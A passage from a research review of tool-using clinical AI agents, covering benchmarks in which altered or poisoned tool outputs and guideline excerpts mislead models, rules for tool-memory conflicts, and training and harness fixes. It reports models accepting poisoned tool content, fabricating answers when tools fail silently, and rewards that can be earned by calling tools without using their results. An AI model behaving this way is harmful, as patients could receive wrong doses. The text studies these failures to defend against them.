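No published study appears to have validated any of these methods on a clinical agent that calls tools. Most require access to the model's weights or internal activity, which companies with closed models generally don't provide. ATHENA-R1 would be a practical place to start, because several studies of these methods used its base model, Qwen3-8B.

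Researchers could run the altered-output test on a few hundred of the agent's answers and check whether attribution scores or a probe, applied to the original answers, predict which answers change. They should include many familiar drugs, because a method that works only for new drugs would add little to a no-tool baseline.

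## When the tool and the model's memory disagree

An agent that always follows its tools would do very well on the altered-output test, but it would also repeat every mistake its tools make. *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) lists three reasons a tool may contradict a model's memory: the tool's data are out of date, it returns misinformation, or the model uses it incorrectly. Someone could also tamper with a source.

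Good evidence supports this objection. In most experiments where researchers give models false evidence, the models accept it, even when it contradicts correct information from their training. That seems to contradict the earlier evidence that models ignore their tools, but the two groups of experiments differ in several ways.

### Trial reports about mustard gas

The toaster in the previous section came from MedCounterFact, a benchmark that Mo and colleagues built from 203 clinical questions. Each question asks whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same with a treatment than with a comparator, and comes with reports of the relevant randomized trials. The correct answers come from Cochrane reviews, which are expert summaries of trial evidence. The researchers replaced the treatment throughout the question and the reports with one of four things:

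- a nonsense word, such as "blirbex"
- a real treatment, usually for a different condition, such as insulin
- an everyday object, such as a bowling ball
- a toxic or illegal substance, such as mustard gas or heroin

This produced 809 altered cases. The nine models ranged from open models with about 7 billion parameters to Llama-3.1-405B, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All of them could answer "Uncertain".

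Without the trial reports, the models chose "Uncertain" more often for the replacements than for the real treatments. With the reports, they gave much the same answers for both. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, concluded that offering people a ladder after a positive HIV test increased the number who started HIV treatment. In up to 80% of responses about toxic substances, the reasoning showed no sign that anything was wrong.

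Mo and colleagues used a sceptical prompt to tell the models to question whether the evidence was plausible and to lean towards "Uncertain" if it wasn't. Even then, each model chose "Uncertain" on average at most 13 percentage points more often for the replacements than for the real treatments. Telling the models they were experienced clinicians made no difference. The researchers also tried two other fixes on two small models. In one, a second model flagged implausible evidence, and in the other, the model answered from memory before it saw the reports. Both fixes made the models slightly more cautious, but the models still mostly followed the evidence.

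Accepting the nonsense words is arguably correct. The drug name Bizengri would look like nonsense to a model trained before 2024, and an agent that rejected every unfamiliar drug name would be useless for new drugs. Accepting the objects and poisons is more worrying. A clinician would want the answer to mention that mustard gas isn't a treatment, even though the question asked only what the studies showed.

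### False results from search engines and calculators

The models in MedCounterFact had no tools to check the reports. Yang, Song and colleagues tested 14 models that called tools themselves, and altered only the part of each tool output relevant to the answer. When a web search returned a plausible false answer, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one, the models adopted it 68.0% of the time. They adopted 40.1% of false claims in another language model's document summaries, and 35.5% of false results from a code executor doing arithmetic.

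A model can reasonably adopt a false search result when the question is about a fact that changes, as many of these were. If it finds a different chancellor online, it may conclude that there has been an election since its training. The better measure of over-reliance is how often models that answered correctly without tools switched to a false output when given one. The rate was 56.4% for search and 33.5% for arithmetic, and for search it was above half even for facts that never change. All 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II after a false search result.

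Stronger models did only slightly better. On a smaller set of questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted about half of the false search results and abandoned 33.3 to 40.0% of their correct answers.

Some models used a false result even when their reasoning identified a problem with it. When Qwen3-235B-Think accepted a false calculation, its reasoning mentioned a conflict 96.0% of the time and contained the correct value 64.2% of the time. Across all models, only 4.2% of the final answers that used a false search result or calculation included a warning, so a clinician who read only the answer would seldom learn of the conflict.

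A model can do worse with false evidence than with none. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues included runs in which the search tool returned no evidence. On general-knowledge questions, GPT-4o scored 65.8 out of 100 with correct results, 52.7 with no evidence and 2.8 with results that were always misleading. On a fact-checking task, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy was 84.2%, 67.1% and 11.0%, in the same order.

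An accuracy of 11.0% is far below what guessing would give, so the model may often have replied that the evidence was insufficient. The misleading results were mostly paragraphs about something else, which makes such replies more likely. The scoring would count them as wrong, but in a clinic they would be much safer than false answers.

### When a correct source is also available

*ClashEval* (2024), the forerunner of many of these studies, shows that a model can reject false text more often without following correct text less often. Wu and colleagues tested six models on 1,294 questions, including the drug doses described earlier. When only the model's own answer was right, GPT-4o adopted the false text 60.8% of the time and Claude Opus 31.3%. When only the text was right, both followed it about 90% of the time.

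Models resist a false claim better if they also see a true one. *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) added false claims to medical questions and tested 11 model configurations. A single false claim changed 51.5% of the answers that had been correct, and 69.5% if it was attributed to an authority such as a guideline. When the models saw a true statement for the right option and a false one for every other option, only 18.7% changed. These rates may be somewhat too high, because reviewers found the original answer clearly still correct in only 84.3% of the items they checked.

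*HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) used longer and more realistic evidence. It has 920 pairs of documents that contradict each other on a yes-or-no health question, such as whether coffee can help people lose weight. The documents average 2,347 words. The table gives accuracy with neither document, one of them, or both.

| Model | No document | Correct only | Incorrect only | Both, correct first | Both, incorrect first |
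|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 97.5% | 64.5% | 94.5% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 80.2% | 95.5% | 42.3% | 83.3% | 78.8% |
| Meditron3-8B | 82.4% | 91.1% | 60.8% | 79.6% | 79.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.9% | 70.0% | 37.8% | 59.6% | 54.4% |

The prompt told the models to answer from the documents, so a model that followed an incorrect document was partly following instructions. The scores without documents are also less impressive than they look, because always answering "no" would have been correct in 73.5% of cases. Comparing the results for the incorrect document alone with those for both documents is more useful. Adding the correct document raised every model's accuracy by at least 16 points, although GPT-4o scored 13 points lower when the incorrect document came first than when it came second.

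Order mattered even more in a study of altered clinical guidelines, *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools* (Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues, 2026). The study gave 21 models 500 invented hospital cases, each with two guideline excerpts. One excerpt was authentic, and the other had a single harmful or suspicious change, such as a higher dose of the anticoagulant enoxaparin or a deleted allergy warning. Asked to pick the more trustworthy excerpt, the models picked the altered one 40.6% of the time.

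The models also picked whichever excerpt came first 72.7% of the time. A model that did this without reading either excerpt would be right in 27.3% of cases when the altered excerpt came first and 72.7% when it came second. The models were actually right in 36.7% and 82.3% of cases, so reading the excerpts added less than ten percentage points in either order.

The study reports that models did worst on the most dangerous changes, with failure rates of 54.2 to 61.7%. But its breakdown by type of change adds up to 12,002 choices, although the models made only 10,500. The figures in the supplementary appendix fit the total better, with failure rates of 58% for deleted warnings, 48% for altered doses and 7% for guidelines marked as outdated.

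Even the 58% is doubtful. Eleven of the 21 models, including the best and the worst overall, scored exactly 40% on the deleted warnings. Perhaps many of these pairs were practically identical because the guideline had no warning to delete, so the models chose by position. Two physicians had checked the pairs, which counts against this explanation, but the models described the excerpts as identical or equivalent in 67.2% of their wrong choices. The order effect is therefore better established than the ranking of dangerous changes.

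### Why other studies find that models ignore their tools

The same model can follow a tool's output in one experiment and disregard it in another. GPT-5.4 adopted about half of the false search results, yet it had the lowest Causal Sensitivity Score when a tool returned cancer records with a changed surgical history. Several differences between the experiments could explain this, and researchers have tested some of them.

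| Difference | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Whether the agent received the output | Most of Soni's models skipped the tool far more often than they ignored its result. |
| Whether the evidence was in the prompt or came from a tool | For six of Yang and colleagues' models, this made little difference to false summaries and only a modest one to search results. They adopted 40.2% of false calculations from a tool but 1.8% of those supplied by the user. |
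| Whether the value was plausible | The 14 models adopted 68.0% of plausible false search answers, 36.9% of invented names or impossible values, and 12.6% of unrelated answers. |
| How well the model knew the fact | Wu and colleagues found that models adopted false text more often when they were less confident in their own answer. |
| Whether the output stated the answer or the model had to infer it | No direct test |
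| Whether the fact was general or about a patient | No direct test |

Part of the contradiction is therefore only apparent, because many agents that "ignore" a tool never call it, so they never receive a false output they could accept. This doesn't explain how GPT-5.4 behaved with the cancer records, because GPT-5.4 had opened much the same sections as the other models.

Such cases most likely occur because the model has to infer what the tool's output means for treatment. A false search result states the wrong answer, so the model only has to repeat it, but with a changed surgical history the model has to work out for itself that the treatment should change. If it doesn't, it gives the usual recommendation. If this explanation is right, models would follow tools that state a conclusion and neglect tools that return only the facts needed to reach one.

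Researchers could test this with the apixaban case. In one version, the tool would return the patient's correct dose, 2.5 mg. In the other, it would return a creatinine of 1.6 mg/dL, and the agent would have to apply the label's rule. The correct dose is the same in both, so any difference in the answers would have to come from the agent's need to infer the dose.

A model has no memory of a particular patient's potassium, so a false value can conflict only with other entries in the record or with what the model knows about plausible values. The high adoption rates for false general facts therefore don't show how an agent would treat a false laboratory result, and this also needs to be tested.

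### Five rules for a conflict

An agent whose tool and memory disagree could follow the tool, follow its memory, report the conflict, look for a second source, or leave the decision to a clinician. Current models mostly follow the tool. *MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues, 2026) recorded whether the tool and the model's memory were each correct on 542 general-knowledge questions. Four small models followed the tool in 86.0 to 93.1% of cases where only the tool was correct, but kept their own answer in only 6.5 to 17.1% of cases where only their memory was correct. When both were wrong, they usually repeated the tool's answer.

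Yang and colleagues tested instructions that resemble three of the other rules. Without any instruction, six models adopted 75.4% of false search results. Asking them to compare a result with their own knowledge reduced this to 67.6%, but it also lowered their accuracy when the results were correct, from 94.2% to 90.9%. Asking them to verify conflicting results with further calls reduced adoption to 70.0% without lowering accuracy. Asking them to report conflicts reduced adoption the least, to 72.0%, although this instruction is mainly meant to inform the user. All three effects are small, so a hospital can't rely on a prompt alone.

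The best rule depends on the kind of fact.

When a patient's record and the model's memory suggest different potassium values, the agent should check that the result is recent and belongs to the right patient, then follow the record, because the model's memory contains nothing about this patient. If the value is implausible, the agent should read the record again. If the value is the same, a clinician has to decide whether to repeat the blood test, since a damaged sample can give a falsely high potassium.

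Zhan and colleagues built MedGuard, software that sits between the agent and a virtual record system and does some of this checking. It rereads the record when a tool's output is out of date, belongs to another patient or conflicts with its stated source. It also repairs failed requests and checks whether orders went through. On tasks the agents could otherwise solve, MedGuard raised their success rate under tool faults by 13.7 to 46.6 percentage points. Removing only the checks on what the agent read lowered success by 6.5 to 15.6 points for three of the four models. Giving the agent instructions for recovering from faults was less effective. Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in 51.2% of faulty runs with instructions and 71.8% with MedGuard. But MedGuard needs a correct record to reread, and with some models it increased the number of wrong changes to the record.

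When the disagreement is about a dose in a drug label, the current label should normally override the model's memory, which may come from an older version, as with capecitabine. The agent should still report a conflict that would change the prescription. In MemToC, two annotators judged 100 conflicts and generally preferred answers that disclosed the disagreement over answers that gave one version without mentioning the conflict.

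An agent should treat guidelines with more caution than labels. *Position* (2026), a critique of how medical AI is evaluated, notes that guidelines are updated very infrequently and that clinicians routinely have to reconcile them with newer evidence and their own experience. An agent that finds newer evidence against a guideline should therefore present both the guideline and the evidence.

When a tool returns a claim from a web page, the agent should look for a second, independent source before using it, because anyone can publish a web page and two pages may have copied the same error. Following memory is most defensible with web claims, especially about long-established facts, but it works only if the model's memory is good. Zhang, Wan and colleagues made agents reject search results that weren't consistent across repeated queries. This helped Qwen2.5-7B but hurt Llama-3.1-8B, which scored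 only 2.9 out of 100 without evidence and so had little reliable memory to use instead.

A model's stated confidence is a poor guide to when its own answer should be trusted. In the guideline study, average confidence was 0.75 for correct choices and 0.65 for wrong ones, and more than a third of the wrong choices had confidence of at least 0.90. *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* argues that clinicians need to know which outputs an agent can handle alone and which they should review. An unresolved conflict between the tool and the model's memory over a dose is a better reason for review than a low confidence score.

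### A dose conflict in numbers

Suppose a newer model correctly recalls that the Cobenfy limit for a 70-year-old is 100/20 mg twice daily, but its label tool returns only the general maximum of 125/30 mg. Without confirmation that the recalled limit is right, the agent can only use a rule that works well across many such questions.

Let *t* be the probability that the tool is wrong and *m* the probability that the memory is wrong, and assume that the two kinds of error are independent. The tool is right and the memory wrong with probability (1 − *t*)*m*. The reverse has probability *t*(1 − *m*). Then

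(1 − *t*)*m* > *t*(1 − *m*) exactly when *m* > *t*

so the agent should follow whichever source is wrong less often on that type of question. Take invented error rates of 2% for the tool and 20% for the memory, and 1,000 questions:

| | Memory right | Memory wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tool right** | 784 | 196 | 980 |
| **Tool wrong** | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| **Total** | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

If the tool and the model's memory never give the same wrong answer, they disagree on 196 + 16 + 4 = 216 questions. The tool is right in 196 of these, or 91%. Always following the tool is therefore better than always following memory, even though it gives the wrong dose of Cobenfy here.

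A second source can catch some of the remaining errors. Suppose the agent consults one whenever the tool and the model's memory disagree, and this source repeats half of the tool's errors but is otherwise correct. The agent gives the dose that two of the three agree on, and refers the question to a clinician if all three differ.

| Rule | Wrong doses | Second checks | Referred to a clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
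| Follow memory | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Follow the tool | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Check a second source | 10 | 216 | 2 |
| Refer every conflict | 0, if the clinician is always right | 0 | 216 |

Checking a second source prevents ten wrong doses in 216 checks, or about one for every 22 checks. A lookup takes seconds and a wrong dose can injure someone, so the checks are easily worth doing. In the Cobenfy case, the agent would only have to open the label's section on older patients. Referring every conflict would send more than a fifth of all questions to clinicians, who might soon stop reading them carefully. Following the tool and reporting each conflict has a similar drawback, because about nine in ten reports would concern a dose that was already correct.

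The more accurate the model's memory, the more likely it is that the tool is wrong when the two disagree. If the memory were wrong on 3% of questions, there would be about 49 conflicts, and the tool would be wrong in 20 of them, or 40%. Checking the same second source would then prevent one wrong dose for every five checks. If the tool were a web search that is wrong 30% of the time, and the model's memory were wrong 20% of the time, the model would do better to follow its memory, except on anything that may have changed since its training.

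The calculation is too optimistic in one respect, because the tool's errors and the model's are not really independent. If a hospital's copy of the capecitabine label predates October 2025 and the model learned the same version, the genetic test will be optional according to both. The agent then finds no conflict and doesn't make a second check. To catch this error, the harness would have to compare the date of the hospital's copy with that of the current label.

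## Making an agent rely on its tools

Developers have tried to make clinical agents use their tools by training the models differently, dividing the work between several models and redesigning the tools. They have mostly measured accuracy, which can also rise because a model remembers more or reasons better. None of the agents below has a published altered-output test, so there is only indirect evidence that these changes made answers depend more on what the tools returned.

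### Training on worked examples

TxAgent learned to use tools from 85,340 reasoning traces, which are worked examples with 281,695 tool calls between them. GPT-4o produced them by playing several roles:

1. A question writer received material from a drug label or disease database and wrote a question, its answer and an explanation. GPT-4o then checked that the source could answer the question.
2. A solver worked through the question, writing a thought and calling real tools at each step.
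3. A helper that could see the correct answer gave the solver hints, and sent it back to work if its answer was wrong.
4. Filters discarded traces with wrong answers, faulty calls or repeated steps.

Two other filters targeted made-up or remembered facts. One removed traces in which a drug or disease identifier appeared before any tool had returned it. The other removed traces that answered from general knowledge instead of tool outputs. The second filter probably missed many cases, because GPT-4o could already answer some of the questions without tools and the helper had all the answers. The helper could steer a solver to the right answer, and the solver could then find a passage to match, making the answer look as if it came from the tools.

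Gao and colleagues trained TxAgent to write the thoughts, calls and answers in these traces, but not to predict the tool outputs, so that it wouldn't memorize them. It must have memorized some drug facts anyway, because the thoughts and answers it was trained on repeat information from the drug labels.

Training on long examples improved accuracy. When the researchers kept only examples with a single reasoning step, accuracy on TreatmentPC fell from 86.8% to 66.9%, though this presumably also left less training data. Removing the written thoughts lowered accuracy by 21.5 points. General training in tool calling was not enough. Two other models built on Llama-3.1-8B for tool calling gave no valid answer to more than half of the DrugPC questions, even with the same tools.

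All of these results measure accuracy. The substitution test described earlier is better evidence that TxAgent uses what its tools return, but Gao and colleagues didn't run it on an agent without this training, so it doesn't show how much the training contributed.

### Rewards for gathering evidence

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts the same question several times, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Gao and colleagues scored ATHENA-R1 on six criteria: whether it answered correctly, used a valid format, gathered evidence, reasoned in several steps, grounded its tool arguments and avoided repeating itself. A grounded argument is presumably one the model took from the question or an earlier output rather than made up.

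Accuracy on TreatmentPC was 39.2% for the base model, 66.5% after training on worked examples and 74.8% after reinforcement learning. The first gain combines the effects of training and tools. The second gain, 8.3 points or about 38 of the 456 cases, is easier to interpret. But each model also matched its own free-text answers to the options in this comparison, so part of the second gain may come from better matching.

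These rewards address skipped and badly formed calls. Calling alone isn't enough, though, as GPT-5's results with required tools showed.

A model can earn a reward for calling tools without using what they return. Suppose a developer asks a model for the apixaban dose for the 82-year-old in the earlier example, and gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0.2 for looking something up and 0.2 for valid arguments in the tool call. The correct dose is 5 mg under the real label, and 2.5 mg under an altered label that requires only one condition for the lower dose.

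| What the agent does | Score with the real label | Score with the altered label |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the label and follows it | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Calls the label tool but answers from memory | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Answers from memory without a call | 1.0 | 0.0 |

With the real label, the reward discourages skipping the call but doesn't distinguish the first two agents. ATHENA-R1's training method compares attempts at the same question, so it reinforces two attempts equally if their scores are equal. The altered label separates their scores by a full point. None of the six rewards that Gao and colleagues list does this.

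A reward based on altered outputs would need some care:

- ATHENA-R1 trained on live tools, so the developer would need copies with editable outputs.
- Code can work out the new correct answer for a dosing rule, but a clinician would have to review changes that affect the choice of treatment.
- The altered values should vary, or the model could simply memorize them.
- Some outputs should be implausible, such as ten times the usual dose, with the reward going to answers that report the problem. Otherwise the training would encourage over-reliance, which is already common.
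- The developer should keep some types of alteration for testing, because the agent may learn to respond only to the types it saw in training.

### One model to gather evidence and another to answer

Xie and Zhang built CureAgent because TxAgent tends to collect good evidence and then not use it. In CureAgent, the pairing described earlier, TxAgent gathers the evidence and Gemini 2.5 Flash writes the answer. Accuracy was 74.7% with one run of each and rose further with more runs.

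| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 30 TxAgent runs, majority vote, no Gemini | 73.5% |
| 10 TxAgent runs, one Gemini run | 78.5% |
| 30 TxAgent runs, one Gemini run | 79.3% |
| 30 TxAgent runs with pooled evidence, three Gemini runs | 80.5% |
| Three groups of 10 TxAgent runs, one Gemini run for each group | 81.4% |
| The same three groups, with web search for Gemini | 83.8% |

Pooling keeps the tool calls that TxAgent made most often, so it can drop a fact that only a few runs found. Xie and Zhang think this is why separate groups did better, although the difference is only 0.9 points.

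Gemini can still answer from memory in this arrangement, because it receives the question along with the evidence. It also receives the reasoning behind TxAgent's most common answer, so it could adopt that answer without checking the evidence. The arrangement may be unnecessary with a stronger model, since a preview of Gemini 3 Pro scored 81.3% with web search alone.

Xie and Zhang measured only accuracy, but their design would make it fairly easy to test whether the agent depends on what its tools return. One model passes all the tool evidence to the other at a single point, so a researcher could change a fact there and rerun only Gemini.

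Longer reasoning and more tools didn't always help the agent. On the validation set, TxAgent's accuracy fell from 94% to 87.9% when its reasoning ran past 12,000 tokens (word fragments). Harder questions probably need longer reasoning, so length may not be the cause. Accuracy also fell from 92.0% to 87.5% when the number of tools grew from about 200 to more than 600, and harder questions are a less likely explanation for that drop.

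### Finding the right tool and the whole label

*MedAI* (Cofala, Schrader and colleagues, 2025) examines an earlier step, the choice of tool. TxAgent's search tool compares what the agent needs with short tool descriptions and returns the ten closest matches. The researchers replaced it with several standard search methods. Keyword search did poorly because a description of one or two sentences rarely contains the exact words of the request. Methods that compare meanings did better, but TxAgent's own version, which Gao and colleagues had trained on medical questions, did best.

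The only change that improved on it was adding DailyMed, a US government database of drug labels. The openFDA tools return selected parts of a label, while the DailyMed tool returns the whole text in one call. That should prevent errors such as giving the general maximum dose of Cobenfy because the geriatric section is missing. But a full label is long, so the agent can overlook the relevant sentence.

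Cofala and colleagues also gave the tool outputs from one TxAgent run to other models, which generally did better with the outputs than without them. But changing the order of the answer options generally lowered accuracy, even with the same evidence. A model that took its answer entirely from the evidence would choose the same drug whether it was option A or option B.

### Fixed calculators and checked citations

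Multiple myeloma is a blood cancer whose treatment can last for decades, so the answer to a clinical question may be spread over hundreds of documents. *Skill-guided agentic reasoning enables longitudinal synthesis of myeloma records at expert-level concordance* (Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that searches these records at a Munich hospital. The agent's harness has several features meant to keep its answers based on the evidence.

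Code, not the language model, calculates three staging scores and a transplant risk score. For example, it assigns stage I of one system if beta-2 microglobulin is below 3.5 mg/L and albumin is at least 3.5 g/dL. Every answer needs citations, and the software flags any citation to a passage the agent never retrieved. The agent may answer "Not documented", which is distinct from "No". If a search finds nothing, the software blocks an identical search and widens the next ones, first by returning more results, then by using only keywords, and finally by dropping the date limits.

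The agent agreed with experts on 80.1% of 469 questions about 100 patients. The same model agreed on 75.8% when given as much of the record as fit in its context window. A simpler search system with the same written instructions for particular types of question reached 79.0%, so most of the gain seems to come from those instructions. Removing the calculators changed agreement by at most 0.4 points, perhaps because few questions asked for a calculated score. A calculator also can't correct wrong inputs, and the transplant score needs 17 yes-or-no facts that the model has to find in the record.

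Unlike most of these studies, this one also measured whether the cited sources supported the agent's answers. Reviewers checked 48 answers that agreed with the experts and 48 that disagreed. The sources fully supported all 48 that agreed and 26 that disagreed. Some of these 26 may not have been wrong, because a hematologist who reviewed all 115 disagreements from the same run judged 50 of them acceptable, ambiguous or due to a mistake in the experts' answer. When an answer had no support, the agent had usually failed to retrieve the right document, but in about one in six of these cases it had retrieved the document and not used it.

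Moll and colleagues didn't test whether the agent's answers depend on what its tools return. The model can't have memorized these patients' test results, but it may well have learned the rules for who is eligible for a treatment.

### Learning from past tool use

An agent can also use its own history to choose tools. *EATS* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six tools for reading chest X-rays. The tools are neural networks, so each is more reliable on some images than on others. After every case, the agent's model scores each tool call on five criteria, including whether the reasoning cited the tool's output and whether that output fits the final answer. For each new case, the agent sees the scores from up to three very similar past cases.

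On 2,500 questions, this raised accuracy by 0.8 points for Qwen3-VL 2B, 1.2 for Qwen3-VL 32B and 2.6 for GPT-5.5 (from 83.1% to 85.7%). The gains are small partly because the agent often had no similar case to consult. With Qwen3-VL 32B, it found one for only a third of the questions.

The agent seems to have chosen its tools better without relying on them much more. For each tool, the average scores for citing the output and for the output's agreement with the answer changed by less than 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1.

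The scoring method also has a weakness, because it credits a tool for agreeing with the final answer. If that answer came from the agent's memory, the agent will come to favor tools that confirm its memory. Li and colleagues tried scoring the calls against the correct answers instead, and accuracy was almost the same (65.1% against 65.2%). The weakness therefore had little effect on accuracy, but it could still affect groundedness.

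### Changing the tools and the harness

A hospital that can't retrain its model can still change the tools and the harness. It should run the altered-output test before and after each change, since the evidence for most of the ideas below is only indirect.

**The harness should check calls before running them.** Missing parameters caused nearly all the failed calls in Demirhan and colleagues' competition entry. TxAgent's tool descriptions mark each parameter as required or optional, so a harness could reject an incomplete call and list the missing parameters. It should also list the accepted parameter names, because Cofala and colleagues saw TxAgent repeat calls after getting the names wrong. The model might invent a value to pass a strict check, such as a weight of 70 kg, so the harness should also check that every patient value in a call appears in the question or in an earlier output.

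**A tool should return an error whenever its result is empty, unreadable or incomplete.** In Sethi and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash fabricated far less when the tool reported a failure than when it failed silently. This evidence is about fabrication, while the evidence for most of the other changes is about accuracy.

**Put the deciding fact where the model will see it.** For the 70-year-old who needs Cobenfy, a tool could return this instead of several pages of label text:

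```
status: complete
drug: Cobenfy
patient group: geriatric
maximum dose: 100/20 mg twice daily
source: FDA label, geriatric dosing
```

The geochemistry study described earlier supports this, but its reports fitted in the context window, and a full drug label or patient record may not. TxAgent has the model summarize long outputs, but a summary can leave out the geriatric limit that the agent needs for its answer. Having code select the relevant section is safer, and the log should keep both the original and the shortened version.

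**Code can copy critical values into the answer.** The model could write "The maximum dose is [geriatric maximum]", and the harness could fill in the value from the tool output. If the label changed to 50/20 mg, the dose in the answer would change too, regardless of what the model learned in training. None of the agents described above is known to do this. The model could still choose the wrong field, such as the general maximum, and the method doesn't work for judgements such as which of two drugs is safer. Labels are also mostly free text, so someone has to extract the values and check them first.

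**An agent should be able to answer that it found nothing.** The myeloma agent can answer "Not documented" instead of guessing, and the status line that Sethi and colleagues required before each answer gives the model a similar option. An agent could overuse this option, so a hospital should also count how often the agent reports evidence as missing when it was available.

The table lists the main failures with the remedies for each. "Accuracy only" means that nobody measured whether the answers became more grounded.

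| Failure | Intervention | Evidence | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent doesn't call a tool | Worked examples and rewards for gathering evidence | ATHENA-R1 calls tools on every case and rose from 39.2% to 74.8%; accuracy only | The calls may not affect the answer |
| The agent calls a tool but answers from memory | A reward based on altered outputs | Not tested in these agents | May encourage over-reliance |
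| The agent collects evidence and doesn't use it | A second model writes the answer | Xie and Zhang: 69.3% to 74.7%; accuracy only | The second model has its own memory |
| The agent picks the wrong tool | Better tool search, or scores from past cases | Li and colleagues: gains of 0.8 to 2.6 points; use of the outputs changed little | Past scores can favour tools that agree with memory |
| The output lacks a section of the label | Full labels from DailyMed | Cofala and colleagues: higher accuracy; accuracy only | Long text is easier to misread |
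| The model miscalculates a score | Fixed calculators | Moll and colleagues: removing them changed agreement by at most 0.4 points | The inputs may be wrong |
| A claim has no source | Checked citations | Moll and colleagues: full support for all 48 sampled answers that matched the experts | Support doesn't establish dependence |
| A call lacks a required parameter | A check before the call | Common in failure logs; no before-and-after test | The model may invent the value |
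| A tool fails silently | Explicit errors | Dishonest responses: 45.3% after a redacted value, 0.0% after a server error | Partial data can look complete |
| The agent doesn't open the relevant section | Short outputs with the deciding fact visible | 71.2% with the report in view, 61.8% with a table of contents; not a clinical test | The code may select the wrong section |
| The model replaces a returned value with a remembered one | Code copies the value into the answer | Follows from the design; not tested in these agents | The model may choose the wrong field |
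| The model guesses when it finds nothing | A status line or a "Not documented" option | The status line cut dishonest responses from 14.1% to 0.9% | The agent may report missing evidence too often |
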